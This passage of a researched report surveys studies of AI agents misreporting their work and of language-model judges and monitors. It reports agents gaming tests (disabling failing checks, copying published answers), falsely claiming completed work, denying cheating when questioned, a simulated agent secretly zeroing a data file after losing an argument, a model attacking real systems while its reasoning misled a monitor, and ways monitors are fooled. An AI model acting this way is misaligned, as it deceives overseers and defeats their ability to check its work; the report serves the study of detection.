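| Opus 4.5 | 166 | 34.3% |
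| Opus 4.6 | 3,741 | 34.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46 | 17.4% |

The researchers warn against comparing the models, because people used them for different tasks, so these figures don't establish that better models oversell less. The figure for Opus 4.7 is also based on eight sessions out of 46, so its true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 31%. The sixfold gap between the two groups of sessions suggests that the users and their tasks matter a great deal.

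Yang and colleagues had people check the reports and got a similar overall figure. They took one report from each of several hundred SWE-chat sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 usable reports. Of those 162 reports, 100 contained two or more. Both studies drew on the same collection, so their agreement is weak evidence about agents outside it.

Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that an agent retracted or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, as in line 7 of the shop's transcript. In 13%, it had misreported a number, an action or the result of a check. For example, one agent added four items to a list of six and reported that the list had grown to 14. Users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to deal with a false claim. The sample includes only false claims that users noticed,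 and the unnoticed ones may be different.

Agents' misleading omissions are harder to count. The Transluce researchers found them difficult to detect because the judge had to check the whole transcript to confirm that an action was missing.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* avoids this problem in its file reviews, because the tools' records show exactly which files an agent never opened. Twelve models carried out five kinds of review, such as a security audit. A file counted as read if even one distinctive line of it reached the agent. Agents still left at least one file unread in 68% of runs.

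| Report on an incomplete review | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed to have read everything | 52.8% |
| Left out the gap without claiming to have read everything | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The models also misled in different ways. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but didn't mention that the review was incomplete in 66%, so most of its misleading reports were selective disclosure.

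These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work, because the researchers built large, tedious collections after smaller ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested fourteen agent set-ups in small repositories where a shortcut would look like a finished job. In 12 runs each, most set-ups never took the shortcut and then reported success, and the worst two did so twice each. A likely reason for the difference is that larger tasks take more work to complete, while claiming to have completed them still takes little effort.

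### Cheating on evaluations

An agent can mislead people by accurately reporting that it completed a task if it cheated to do so. In late 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, searched its own evaluation transcripts for cheating. A language model flagged suspicious runs, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

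It found only a few such cases on most tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a secret string, GPT-5 three times got the string from solutions published online, and o3 did so once. On a test with about 500 real software bugs, o3 twice looked up how the developers had later fixed the problem, and o4-mini passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. In one of these, it disabled the failing check.

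In a third test, agents were asked to attack a server through a particular known flaw. Several models achieved the required effect another way. GPT-4o, for example, sent endless random data until the server stopped responding.

Failed attempts were much more common. Every model guessed at a Cybench string at least once, and none guessed correctly. Some agents edited the tests that would grade them, but the scoring system restored the originals before grading.

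CAISI acknowledges that its tool may have missed cases of cheating, and newer models have since produced far more. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks. When models had no instruction against cheating, 37% of successful runs involved it. Kouremetis contrasts this with cheating in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs, but that figure is a share of all runs, including failures, so the real gap is smaller. A strict warning with explicit penalties cut the cheating rate from 33% to 8.5%, but for four of the models, a warning increased it.

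The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker compares recent models on ordinary tasks by the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The figures below for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

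| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary very widely, and Google's models alone cover most of the range, so a customer can't judge an agent by its developer. The rates also don't measure how honestly agents report their work, because an agent that cheats and openly says so still counts as cheating, while one that never cheats might still exaggerate.

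Some agents hide what they did when asked. The UK AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks with clear rules. The models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When testers questioned them afterwards, the models often failed to admit it and described their cheating as wrong less than half the time (Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026)). In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied an action.

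### Error, overconfidence, habit and intent

The sentence "All tests pass" misleads the shop's owner whatever caused the agent to write it. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, but no one can identify it from the sentence alone.

The agent may have made a mistake, for example by misreading "1 passed" as the result for the whole set of tests. If so, the transcript should contain something the agent could have misread. Misreading doesn't explain the case of the sixteen empty replies, because blank replies contain nothing that could be misread as sixteen particular decisions. An agent that reads carelessly should also sometimes make the opposite error and report a passing test as a failure. Researchers could check this by repeating the task many times and counting both kinds of error.

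An overconfident agent concludes from too little evidence that its repair works. Before running the hidden tests, a researcher could ask the agent how likely each repair is to work, then compare its answers with the results. An agent that says 95% and is right half the time is overconfident. *Why do models task game* found that models that cheat more as agents also tend to invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. The pattern could reflect a general tendency to bluff, though the post notes that it could also come from differences in developers' priorities.

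A model could write the same sentence out of a habit learned from reward, without believing it. If the graders used in training prefer reports that sound successful, the model will learn to write them. It could also pick up the habit from training runs in which every report is true. When every task is easy enough to finish, a model that learns to do the work gets the same reward as one that learns to announce that the work is done, and the two behave differently only on harder tasks.

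To test this explanation, a developer would have to train copies of a model with different rewards and compare their reports. The nearest public evidence comes from OpenAI, which says o3 made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports that the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 94% of their incomplete file reviews. Nobody has published results for a version without the new training, so it may still have helped somewhat.

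Showing that an agent intended to mislead requires the most evidence. The agent must have had the true information, had an honest option, and chosen its words because of what the reader would believe. The agent's written reasoning can provide some of this evidence. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents had to pass tests that contradicted the written specification. Among those that cheated, 97% recognised the conflict in their reasoning and 35% considered whether anyone would catch them. Most of the cheating was therefore not a simple mistake. But the cheating disappeared in every model when the researchers added one sentence stating the rule, which suggests that the agents weren't determined to cheat.

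*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case from a simulation. Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent that had objected to an experiment and lost the argument. It replaced a data file with zeros, so that the experiment would run but do nothing. While writing its status update, it considered mentioning the zeros, decided against it, and reported a successful run. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked specific questions about what the experiment had used.

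Gemini secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario. One other model did so once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, partly by trying them on Gemini. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. The case shows that an agent can deliberately leave out the decisive fact, but it doesn't measure how often agents do so at work.

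A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because it may leave out what drove the model's behaviour. A stronger test would keep the task the same and vary only whether the agent expects someone to check its report. If the agent made fewer false claims when it expected a check, it would be taking the reader into account. But training could have taught it to do that, so a habit learned from reward and an intention to mislead may be the same thing.

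### Training models to confess

If agents learned to exaggerate because of how they were rewarded, changing the rewards might make them more candid. OpenAI researchers have tried this with "confessions". After doing its task, the model is told to write a second report that lists what the task required, whether it met each requirement, and anything it was unsure about. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a tip line where people can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep what they gained from the offence.

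The method depends on that last feature, even though it sounds perverse. Barak and colleagues give the example of a hard programming task that a model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of faking. Suppose the confession judge accepts a false denial half the time and an honest confession 80% of the time. If each success is worth 1, the expected rewards are as follows.

| What the model does | Task | Confession | Total |
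|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the task and reports honestly | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Cheats and denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cheats and confesses | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Confessing earns the highest total reward, even though the judge is easy to fool. If the developers took back the task reward from a model that confessed, the last total in the table would fall to 0.8 and denial would earn more. The table also shows that confessions only make cheating visible and don't discourage it, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge.

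The argument depends on the judge accepting honest confessions more often than false denials. This seems plausible, because checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for hidden ones. In one experiment that supports this assumption, a model had to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and a judge that was bad at counting graded the results. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whatever their real length, and the judge got worse at spotting failures. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

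In later tests on other kinds of misbehaviour, training made models more likely to admit breaking a requirement. Before training, they had often said they weren't sure. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), in which the instructions warned that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. Most of the apparent failures came from models that admitted giving wrong answers but didn't admit doing it to stay under the limit. A reader of such a confession would learn what the model did but not why, which is more important.

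Confessions may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, because their format is fixed. Barak and colleagues found that in many cases a monitor did worse with a confession than with the model's ordinary reasoning, though confessions helped in some. They see confessions and reasoning as complementary, particularly if future models write down less of their reasoning.

Researchers have also tried other ways to get honest reports. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool at the moment they misbehave. In their tests, this cut undetected successful misconduct by GPT-4.1 from 56% to 6%, with almost no false reports. The reports and an outside monitor caught different cases, so using both worked best. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest "persona" in a separate add-on that developers switch off while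 the model works, so training the persona can't change how the model does its job.

Training a model to be honest about small things may also make it honest about larger ones. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit factual mistakes. When questioned later, these models revealed hidden goals almost every time, whereas the original model lied. *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on* reports that the training works better when models learn to admit to wrong answers they never gave than to their own. Researchers who use this method should therefore check whether it makes models confess to things they haven't done.

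All of these methods depend on the agent knowing that something is wrong. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to give an inaccurate confession when they had been confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. The agent in the shop might well confess that it never reran the refund test. But if it wrongly believes that its own test covered a double-click, it will honestly report that customers can no longer be charged twice.

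## Language models as judges of agent transcripts

A monitor has to find the mistakes that an agent doesn't confess, including those it hasn't noticed.

### What a judge model reads and returns

A developer gives the judge instructions, which might describe the task, list the rules the agent had to follow and ask whether the run should pass. The developer also decides how much of the transcript to include. At minimum, this is the user's request and the agent's final reply. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses two fuller formats. One lists each tool call with its result, such as a weather request for Paris and the answer "15C, partly cloudy". The other adds the thoughts that the agent wrote before each call. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors commonly read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

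A judge usually returns a pass or a fail, but developers can ask for more detail. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), the judges that read whole transcripts first wrote their reasons, then gave a verdict, the step where the run went wrong, the kind of fault and how confident they were.

To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need runs for which they already know the right verdict. Mohammadi created such runs using a simulated customer support desk. A script handled each request correctly, and a second program then changed one step to create each faulty version. The test set contained 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones.

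A judge can give a false pass to a faulty run or raise a false alarm about a clean one. The table gives the counts for three judges.

| Judge model | What it read and did | False passes (300 faulty runs) | False alarms (100 clean runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Read the request and final reply, and judged the reply | 116 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Read the whole transcript and checked each step | 43 | 0 |
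| Llama 3.1 8B | Read the whole transcript and checked each step | 3 | 100 |

Llama has by far the fewest false passes, but only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, multiplies the share of bad runs that a monitor catches by the share of good runs that it passes, so a monitor that flags every run scores 0. On this measure, the reply-only judge scores 0.41 (0.61 × 0.67), the same model scores 0.86 when it checks each step, and Llama scores 0. Tossing a coin would score 0.25.

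A good score can be misleading if faults are rare. The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that at that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

Ordinary transcripts don't come with correct verdicts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its own cheating monitor on examples people had found by hand, and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. AISI sensibly treats the monitor's counts as lower limits, because the monitor may have missed some cases. The examples people find by hand may also be easier for a monitor to catch.

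### Faults that never reach the reply

Suppose a support agent refunds a customer without checking whether the order qualifies. The order does qualify, the amount is correct, and the agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way. A judge that sees only this reply cannot detect the skipped check, because an agent that had checked would have sent the same reply. The developer still needs to know about the skipped check, because the next customer's order might not qualify.

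Mohammadi tested four kinds of fault that left the agent's reply unchanged: skipping the eligibility check, refunding the wrong amount, looking up the order again instead of reading the refund policy, and asking for the policy on a product that didn't exist. The judge that saw only the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the fault.

But the reply-only judge flagged the original, correct versions of those runs just as often. It seems to have flagged certain kinds of replies whether or not the run was faulty. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, so a fault inserted into one of those runs would probably appear to be detected. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of original runs that a judge flags from the share of faulty versions that it flags. For these four faults, the reply-only judge's difference was zero. A developer who tested it only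 on faulty runs would have credited it with detecting as many as three-quarters of them.

When the same model read the whole transcript and checked each step, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. Both the extra material and the instructions contributed to this result. In a later experiment, Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply. The difference in flag rates between faulty runs and their originals fell from 100 percentage points to 69. The model still caught every refund that was unchecked or for the wrong amount, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had repeated the order lookup.

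Checking each step did not reliably catch invented statements. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure perfectly but added an invented statement to its reply. The judge caught only 9 of these statements, and 8 of those were the same sentence about a voucher. In one run that the judge passed, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription, although no record mentioned one. The judge found all six steps correct and gave a stated confidence of 0.92.

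This is a serious gap because real agents' reports often contain false or unsupported claims, as the previous section described. A developer could ask the judge to cite the transcript line that supports each statement in the report. In the shop example, the judge would look for a line supporting "All tests pass" and find that the refund test had failed and was never rerun. Mohammadi didn't test a separate check of this kind. A similar checklist helped Fox and colleagues' judges find omissions in medical notes, but the judges still missed most of them.

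Asking the same judge several times is a less promising remedy. Mohammadi took the majority verdict from three attempts, which raised the time per run from about 10 to 30 seconds without measurably improving accuracy. In 32 of the 42 runs where the majority verdict missed an invented statement, none of the three attempts had flagged it.

Inserted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. When Mohammadi had a Qwen model handle 60 requests with no inserted faults, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, in all of which the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 early stops that Mohammadi had inserted. The seven runs it missed all ended with a reply that read as if the request had been resolved. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47 runs in which the checker had found nothing wrong.

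Both judges are small models from 2024, and the experiment covers one simulated support desk. Current frontier models would probably catch more of the invented statements, but they still couldn't find a skipped check in a reply that doesn't mention it.

### Judges that can inspect the agent's work

A judge with tools can run some of the tests the agent skipped. For the online shop, it could open a copy of the site, send two payments a fraction of a second apart and check the charges.

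*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this kind of access helps. It uses 516 runs of 155 tasks, with each run labelled a success or failure. The tasks involve searching the web, changing files or databases, or editing presentations, documents or spreadsheets.

For tasks that changed something, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, which the judge could then inspect. For searches, the judge could open web pages. When one agent reported that a film had opened in China and the United States on the same day in 2024, the judge confirmed both dates on the sites the agent had cited.

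Thirteen models judged the runs by reading alone. Two of them, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, also judged the whole set with tools. Shi and colleagues scored the judges with F1, which combines the share of a judge's passes that were correct with the share of successful runs that it passed. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59 to 72 out of 100, and DeepSeek's from 64 to 77. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75, so a weaker model with tools may do about as well as a stronger one without them.

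Four more models judged a smaller set of tasks with and without tools. Tools improved 11 of their 12 scores. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the file tasks, which fell from 70 to 63.

F1 is a generous measure for monitors because it gives a lot of credit for passing good work. The published error rates imply that a judge who passed every run would score about 67. GPT-5 mini scored lower than that without tools and only slightly higher with them.

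The error rates are more useful to someone who wants to catch failures. These are DeepSeek's.

| Task | False passes, reading only | False passes, with tools | False alarms, reading only | False alarms, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with many linked steps | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |
| Searches for many items | 44% | 41% | 30% | 17% |
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Databases | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
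| Presentations | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |
| Documents | 39% | 28% | 25% | 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

Tools helped DeepSeek confirm good work more than they helped it catch bad work. With tools, it raised fewer false alarms on every kind of task, but its false passes fell substantially only for databases, documents and spreadsheets, and rose for searches with many linked steps. It still accepted about half of the failed file tasks.

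GPT-5 mini's results are more encouraging on some tasks. Its false passes fell from 37% to 9% on spreadsheets and from 40% to 18% on searches for many items. The office results are less certain for both models because the samples are small, with only 24 runs involving documents, for instance.

When DeepSeek misjudged a file task, it had usually misread what a tool returned (56% of errors) or drawn the wrong conclusion from correct evidence (37%). The judges rarely failed because they picked the wrong tool. In one task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge noticed this and considered the correct interpretation of the instruction, but passed the run because the agent's interpretation was "defensible". A clearer pass condition, such as "no file with a duplicate may remain outside the folder", might have prevented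 the error.

In another run, an agent was supposed to fix a bug in a program but changed an unrelated line. The judge read the whole file but mostly tried to work out whether the agent's change made sense. It never checked the line that contained the bug. An agent can therefore misdirect a judge without writing anything false, and even a judge with tools is vulnerable if it checks only what the agent changed.

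A third failure had a simpler cause. The judge looked for a file the agent should have created, confirmed that it didn't exist and concluded that the run had failed, but the system recorded a pass. Shi and colleagues suggest that the judge reached a length limit before giving its final verdict, or that the software read the verdict from the wrong place. Developers should check for such errors before blaming a judge's reasoning.

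Shi and colleagues describe judging with tools as substantially more expensive, so they tested only two models on the full set. Each office run also needed its own cloud computer so the judge could inspect the result without disturbing other runs. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 72 with low reasoning effort, 76 with medium and 74 with high. Letting DeepSeek take more turns with the tools helped on every task tested, though the largest gains came from the first few extra turns.

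The method also works only when someone can recreate the situation, so the researchers left out searches for prices and other facts that change quickly, and office tasks with unstable screens. Much of an agent's real work is harder to recreate. A judge can't replay an email that a customer has already answered, for instance, though it may be able to read the mail server's record of it.

To limit costs, a developer might have one judge read every transcript and send only some runs to a second judge with tools. These should include the runs that the first judge flagged, the runs that could do the most harm, and a random sample of those that passed. If the developer sent only the flagged runs, the second judge would never see the runs that the first had wrongly passed.

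### Telling a judge what will happen to the agent

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Over Content* that telling a judge why its verdict matters can make the judge more lenient. Developers may be tempted to do this, perhaps hoping it will judge more carefully.

Three judge models rated 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. Each judge rated every answer without extra information and then with each of three messages. One message warned that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, and another warned of permanent shutdown. The third promised that models with consistently high scores would reach millions of users. This produced 18,240 judgments.

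The largest shift in the main results was 9.8 percentage points. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful answers without a message and 23.3% with a message promising wide deployment, a drop of about 15 answers out of 150. The paper's abstract seems to attribute this drop to the threat of retraining or shutdown, but on the same answers the retraining message reduced the rate by 7.1 points and the shutdown message by 2.3.

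Gupta and colleagues had expected the deployment message to make judges stricter, since a mistake could then affect more people. They suggest that training may have made the models avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important.

The effect was usually much smaller than the headline figure. The paper gives average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points across two sets of safety questions, but its detailed results imply averages of only 0.3 to 2.6. The leniency was also much clearer in HarmBench, where 30 of 36 comparisons moved towards leniency and 3 towards strictness, than in WildGuard, where the counts were 16 and 13.

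A third set, made up of ordinary questions, produced some larger shifts. When DeepSeek-V3 read the deployment message, the share of the 80 flawed answers it flagged fell by 12.5 percentage points. But all three judges became stricter towards answers that refused to help, so the direction of the effect also depended on the material.

The consequences themselves may not have caused the shift. All three messages began with the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", and the experiment had no message that paired this opening with an irrelevant fact. If such a message had also made the judges more lenient, the cause would be the extra text and not the stated consequences for the other model. The researchers tested three open models on single answers, so the size of the effect on current monitors reading long transcripts is unknown.

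Gupta and colleagues also searched the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 for signs that it had considered the messages, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal this bias. That may be right, but the search terms included everyday words such as "consequence" and "production". It would be odd if none of them came up in thousands of discussions of harmful answers, so someone should check that the search worked.

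Despite these weaknesses, the practical lesson is reasonable because following it takes very little effort. A judge's prompt should include the task, the rules that applied, what counts as a pass and where to find the evidence. It doesn't need to include whether a failure will lead to retraining or a pass to a product launch. The developer can apply those consequences afterwards, in software or through a person who reads the verdict.

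A judge should know what harm the agent's actions could cause. For example, it should know that a database contains the only copy of customers' records, because that affects how careful the agent should have been. If a developer can't avoid also telling the judge what depends on its verdict, they can run the judge on the same transcripts with and without that information and count the verdicts that change.

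### What written reasoning adds to the evidence

Actions often have more than one explanation. An agent may delete a log file to free up space or to hide an error, using the same command in both cases. If the agent wrote beforehand that the log would reveal its mistake, the monitor has good reason to flag the run. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

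A monitor can also use an agent's reasoning to decide what to check. In the shop, the agent wrote that before charging the card, it would check whether the order was already paid. A monitor with knowledge of payment systems might then consider what happens if two requests arrive before the first payment is recorded.

But the agent wrote the reasoning as well as the final report. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that changing an agent's account of its work, but not its actions, could greatly increase a judge's false passes, much as a better advocate could change verdicts in the legal experiment.

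A monitor should give more weight to reasoning that counts against the agent than to reasoning that excuses it. An agent has little to gain from writing that it is about to disable a failing test if it isn't. A false excuse is as easy to write as a true one, so the monitor should check excuses against the tool outputs. Incriminating reasoning can still cause false alarms, because an agent may consider disabling the test, decide that this would be cheating and fix the program properly.

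A developer could have a judge assess each run twice, first from the actions and tool results alone and then with the reasoning included. If the reasoning exposes a problem, the run should fail or go to a person. If including the reasoning changes the verdict from fail to pass, a person should look at what changed it. This would cost about twice as much as judging each run once, and nobody appears to have published a test of the whole procedure.

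A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), can mislead even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. In a difficult medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex strongly influenced the models' answers, but their reasoning almost never mentioned it. The models needed to reason in writing to do the task, so someone monitoring them might have expected the text to contain everything important.

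This result also limits what a judge's explanation can prove, because a judge may give sensible reasons for passing a run when something else influenced the verdict. To find out what influences the verdict, a developer has to change one thing at a time, as Mohammadi did with faults and Suttle and Lillis did with advocates.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that a model's reasoning might not stay readable if training rewards only correct results, because nothing then requires it to. Training that rewards short or inoffensive reasoning could also make the reasoning a less accurate guide to how the model reached its decision. If developers repeatedly adjust training to fix problems that a monitor finds in the reasoning, they may gradually favour models whose reasoning doesn't reveal problems.

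In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitoring relies on are weakening. AISI still considers monitoring useful, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

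Developers may be able to slow or partly reverse the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to include in its reasoning as much information as possible about its eventual output. The method restored much of what monitors could learn from models whose reasoning had become less informative, including some trained under pressure from a monitor. On three benchmarks, it also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models whose reasoning had not deteriorated in this way. The method also aims to avoid making models better at choosing what their reasoning reveals, because a model with that skill could write detailed reasoning that omits what a monitor most needs.

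## How AI agents differ from human applicants as authors of evidence

Developers can train a model to explain its decisions more fully because its explanations change with what they reward. People who ask for tax relief or disability benefits also change their explanations when they learn what succeeds. The similarity suggests an argument about AI monitors:

1. People who know or guess what an automated adjudicator rewards adapt their evidence to it.
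2. Some of this adaptation wins verdicts that the facts don't justify.
3. AI agents write much of the evidence that monitors read.
4. Agents' accounts also adapt to what their judges reward.
5. Monitors will therefore give some false passes because of how agents describe their work, unless developers have better checks than the institutions that judge people.

The Kenya experiment is good evidence that people adapt, and tax advisers and claims companies make a living partly from helping them do it.

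The evidence that adapting wins undeserved verdicts is patchier. People in Colombia and Kenya won such verdicts, but by changing numbers and behaviour rather than wording. Nobody seems to have measured how often wording alone changes a tax decision, a veteran's rating or a content appeal. The best evidence about wording comes from Suttle and Lillis's trials, which used language models instead of people and couldn't show whether the changed verdicts were worse.

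The human cases are therefore a weak basis for predicting how often monitors will fail. They are more useful for suggesting what to test in agents, and researchers have now tested some of it.

Agents write much of the evidence about their own work. The table compares their position with that of the people in earlier sections.

| Case | Who writes the record | Who can check it | Does anyone argue the other side? | How parties learn what works | What a false statement can cost |
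|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax penalty requests | The taxpayer, and the employee who enters the answers | The IRS, from filing records and documents such as hospital letters | No | The IRS manual, advisers, repeated calls | The relief, and possibly prosecution for a deliberate lie |
| Veterans' disability claims | The veteran, doctors and VA examiners | The VA, from older medical records or a new examination | No | Advisers, claims companies, chatbots | The benefit, and possibly prosecution for fraud |
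| Content appeals | The user, who wrote both the post and the explanation | Moderators can read earlier posts but can't verify a purpose | Usually not | The platform's notice and its menu of explanations | Usually only the appeal |
| Court filings | Both parties and their lawyers | The opponent and the judge | Yes | Legal training and past rulings | Fines, or suspension from practice |
| AI agents' transcripts | Mostly the agent, apart from the request and the tools' replies | The developer, from logs, inspections and repeated runs | Usually not | Training, instructions and feedback during the run | A lower reward if a grader notices during training, and otherwise usually nothing |

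### An account that persuaded a monitor

A veteran's file usually contains notes that other doctors wrote before the claim. An agent's transcript has less such material, so a monitor may have little to check the agent's own account against.

In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), Khalifa and colleagues produced more false passes by rewriting only the agents' reasoning. Something similar has since happened without anyone rewriting the reasoning. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated.

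Anthropic later tried new monitors on the main incidents. These monitors read agents' reasoning, and they caught the other incidents but missed this one because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. Separate monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch this behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic relied too much on Claude's account. Its first report, in July, said Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. It found no evidence that Claude knew its reasoning was misleading, so a reader who looked only for deliberate lies could have missed the problem.

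### Training against a grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a program that checks for a correct answer, but for many tasks it is another language model. The agent then gets feedback from that judge on thousands of attempts, so it can learn much more about what the judge accepts than a taxpayer can learn about the IRS by calling three times.

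In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as its judge. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. As training went on, the judge awarded more and more reward, but the share of correct solutions rose for a while and then fell. Although the judge itself never changed, its verdicts agreed less and less with the correct answers. A developer who had tested the judge before training would have overestimated how well it would judge the trained model.

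In another version, the researchers also trained a critic to argue that each solution was wrong. The judge then stayed accurate for much longer. At its peak, the model solved 74.7% of the problems, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. But a critic rewarded for winning can also exploit the judge. In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words, which left it less room to explain a subtle mistake.

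Detailed grading criteria don't remove the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. A grader checked each answer against a list of points, and a panel of three stronger models checked the grader. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the model's newly credited points the whole panel rejected.

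| Grader used in training | Medical: new credits rejected | Science: new credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weaker grader, by the end the model was mostly learning to get credit it hadn't earned. For example, the grader would accept an answer that made only one of the two points a criterion required. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but far fewer. The panel can be wrong too, but the count is cautious because all three members had to reject a credit for it to count as unearned.

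Using a better grader also doesn't fix a bad list. Even when the model was trained with the stronger grader, judges preferred its answers to the original model's only if they used the list. Judges who assessed overall quality without the list preferred the original model's answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The list mostly rewarded including things, much as the school in Hardt and colleagues' example rewarded owning books.

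Agents that use tools can learn this too. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned during training to produce output that its judge wrongly passed. In that case, one additional check stopped the behavior.

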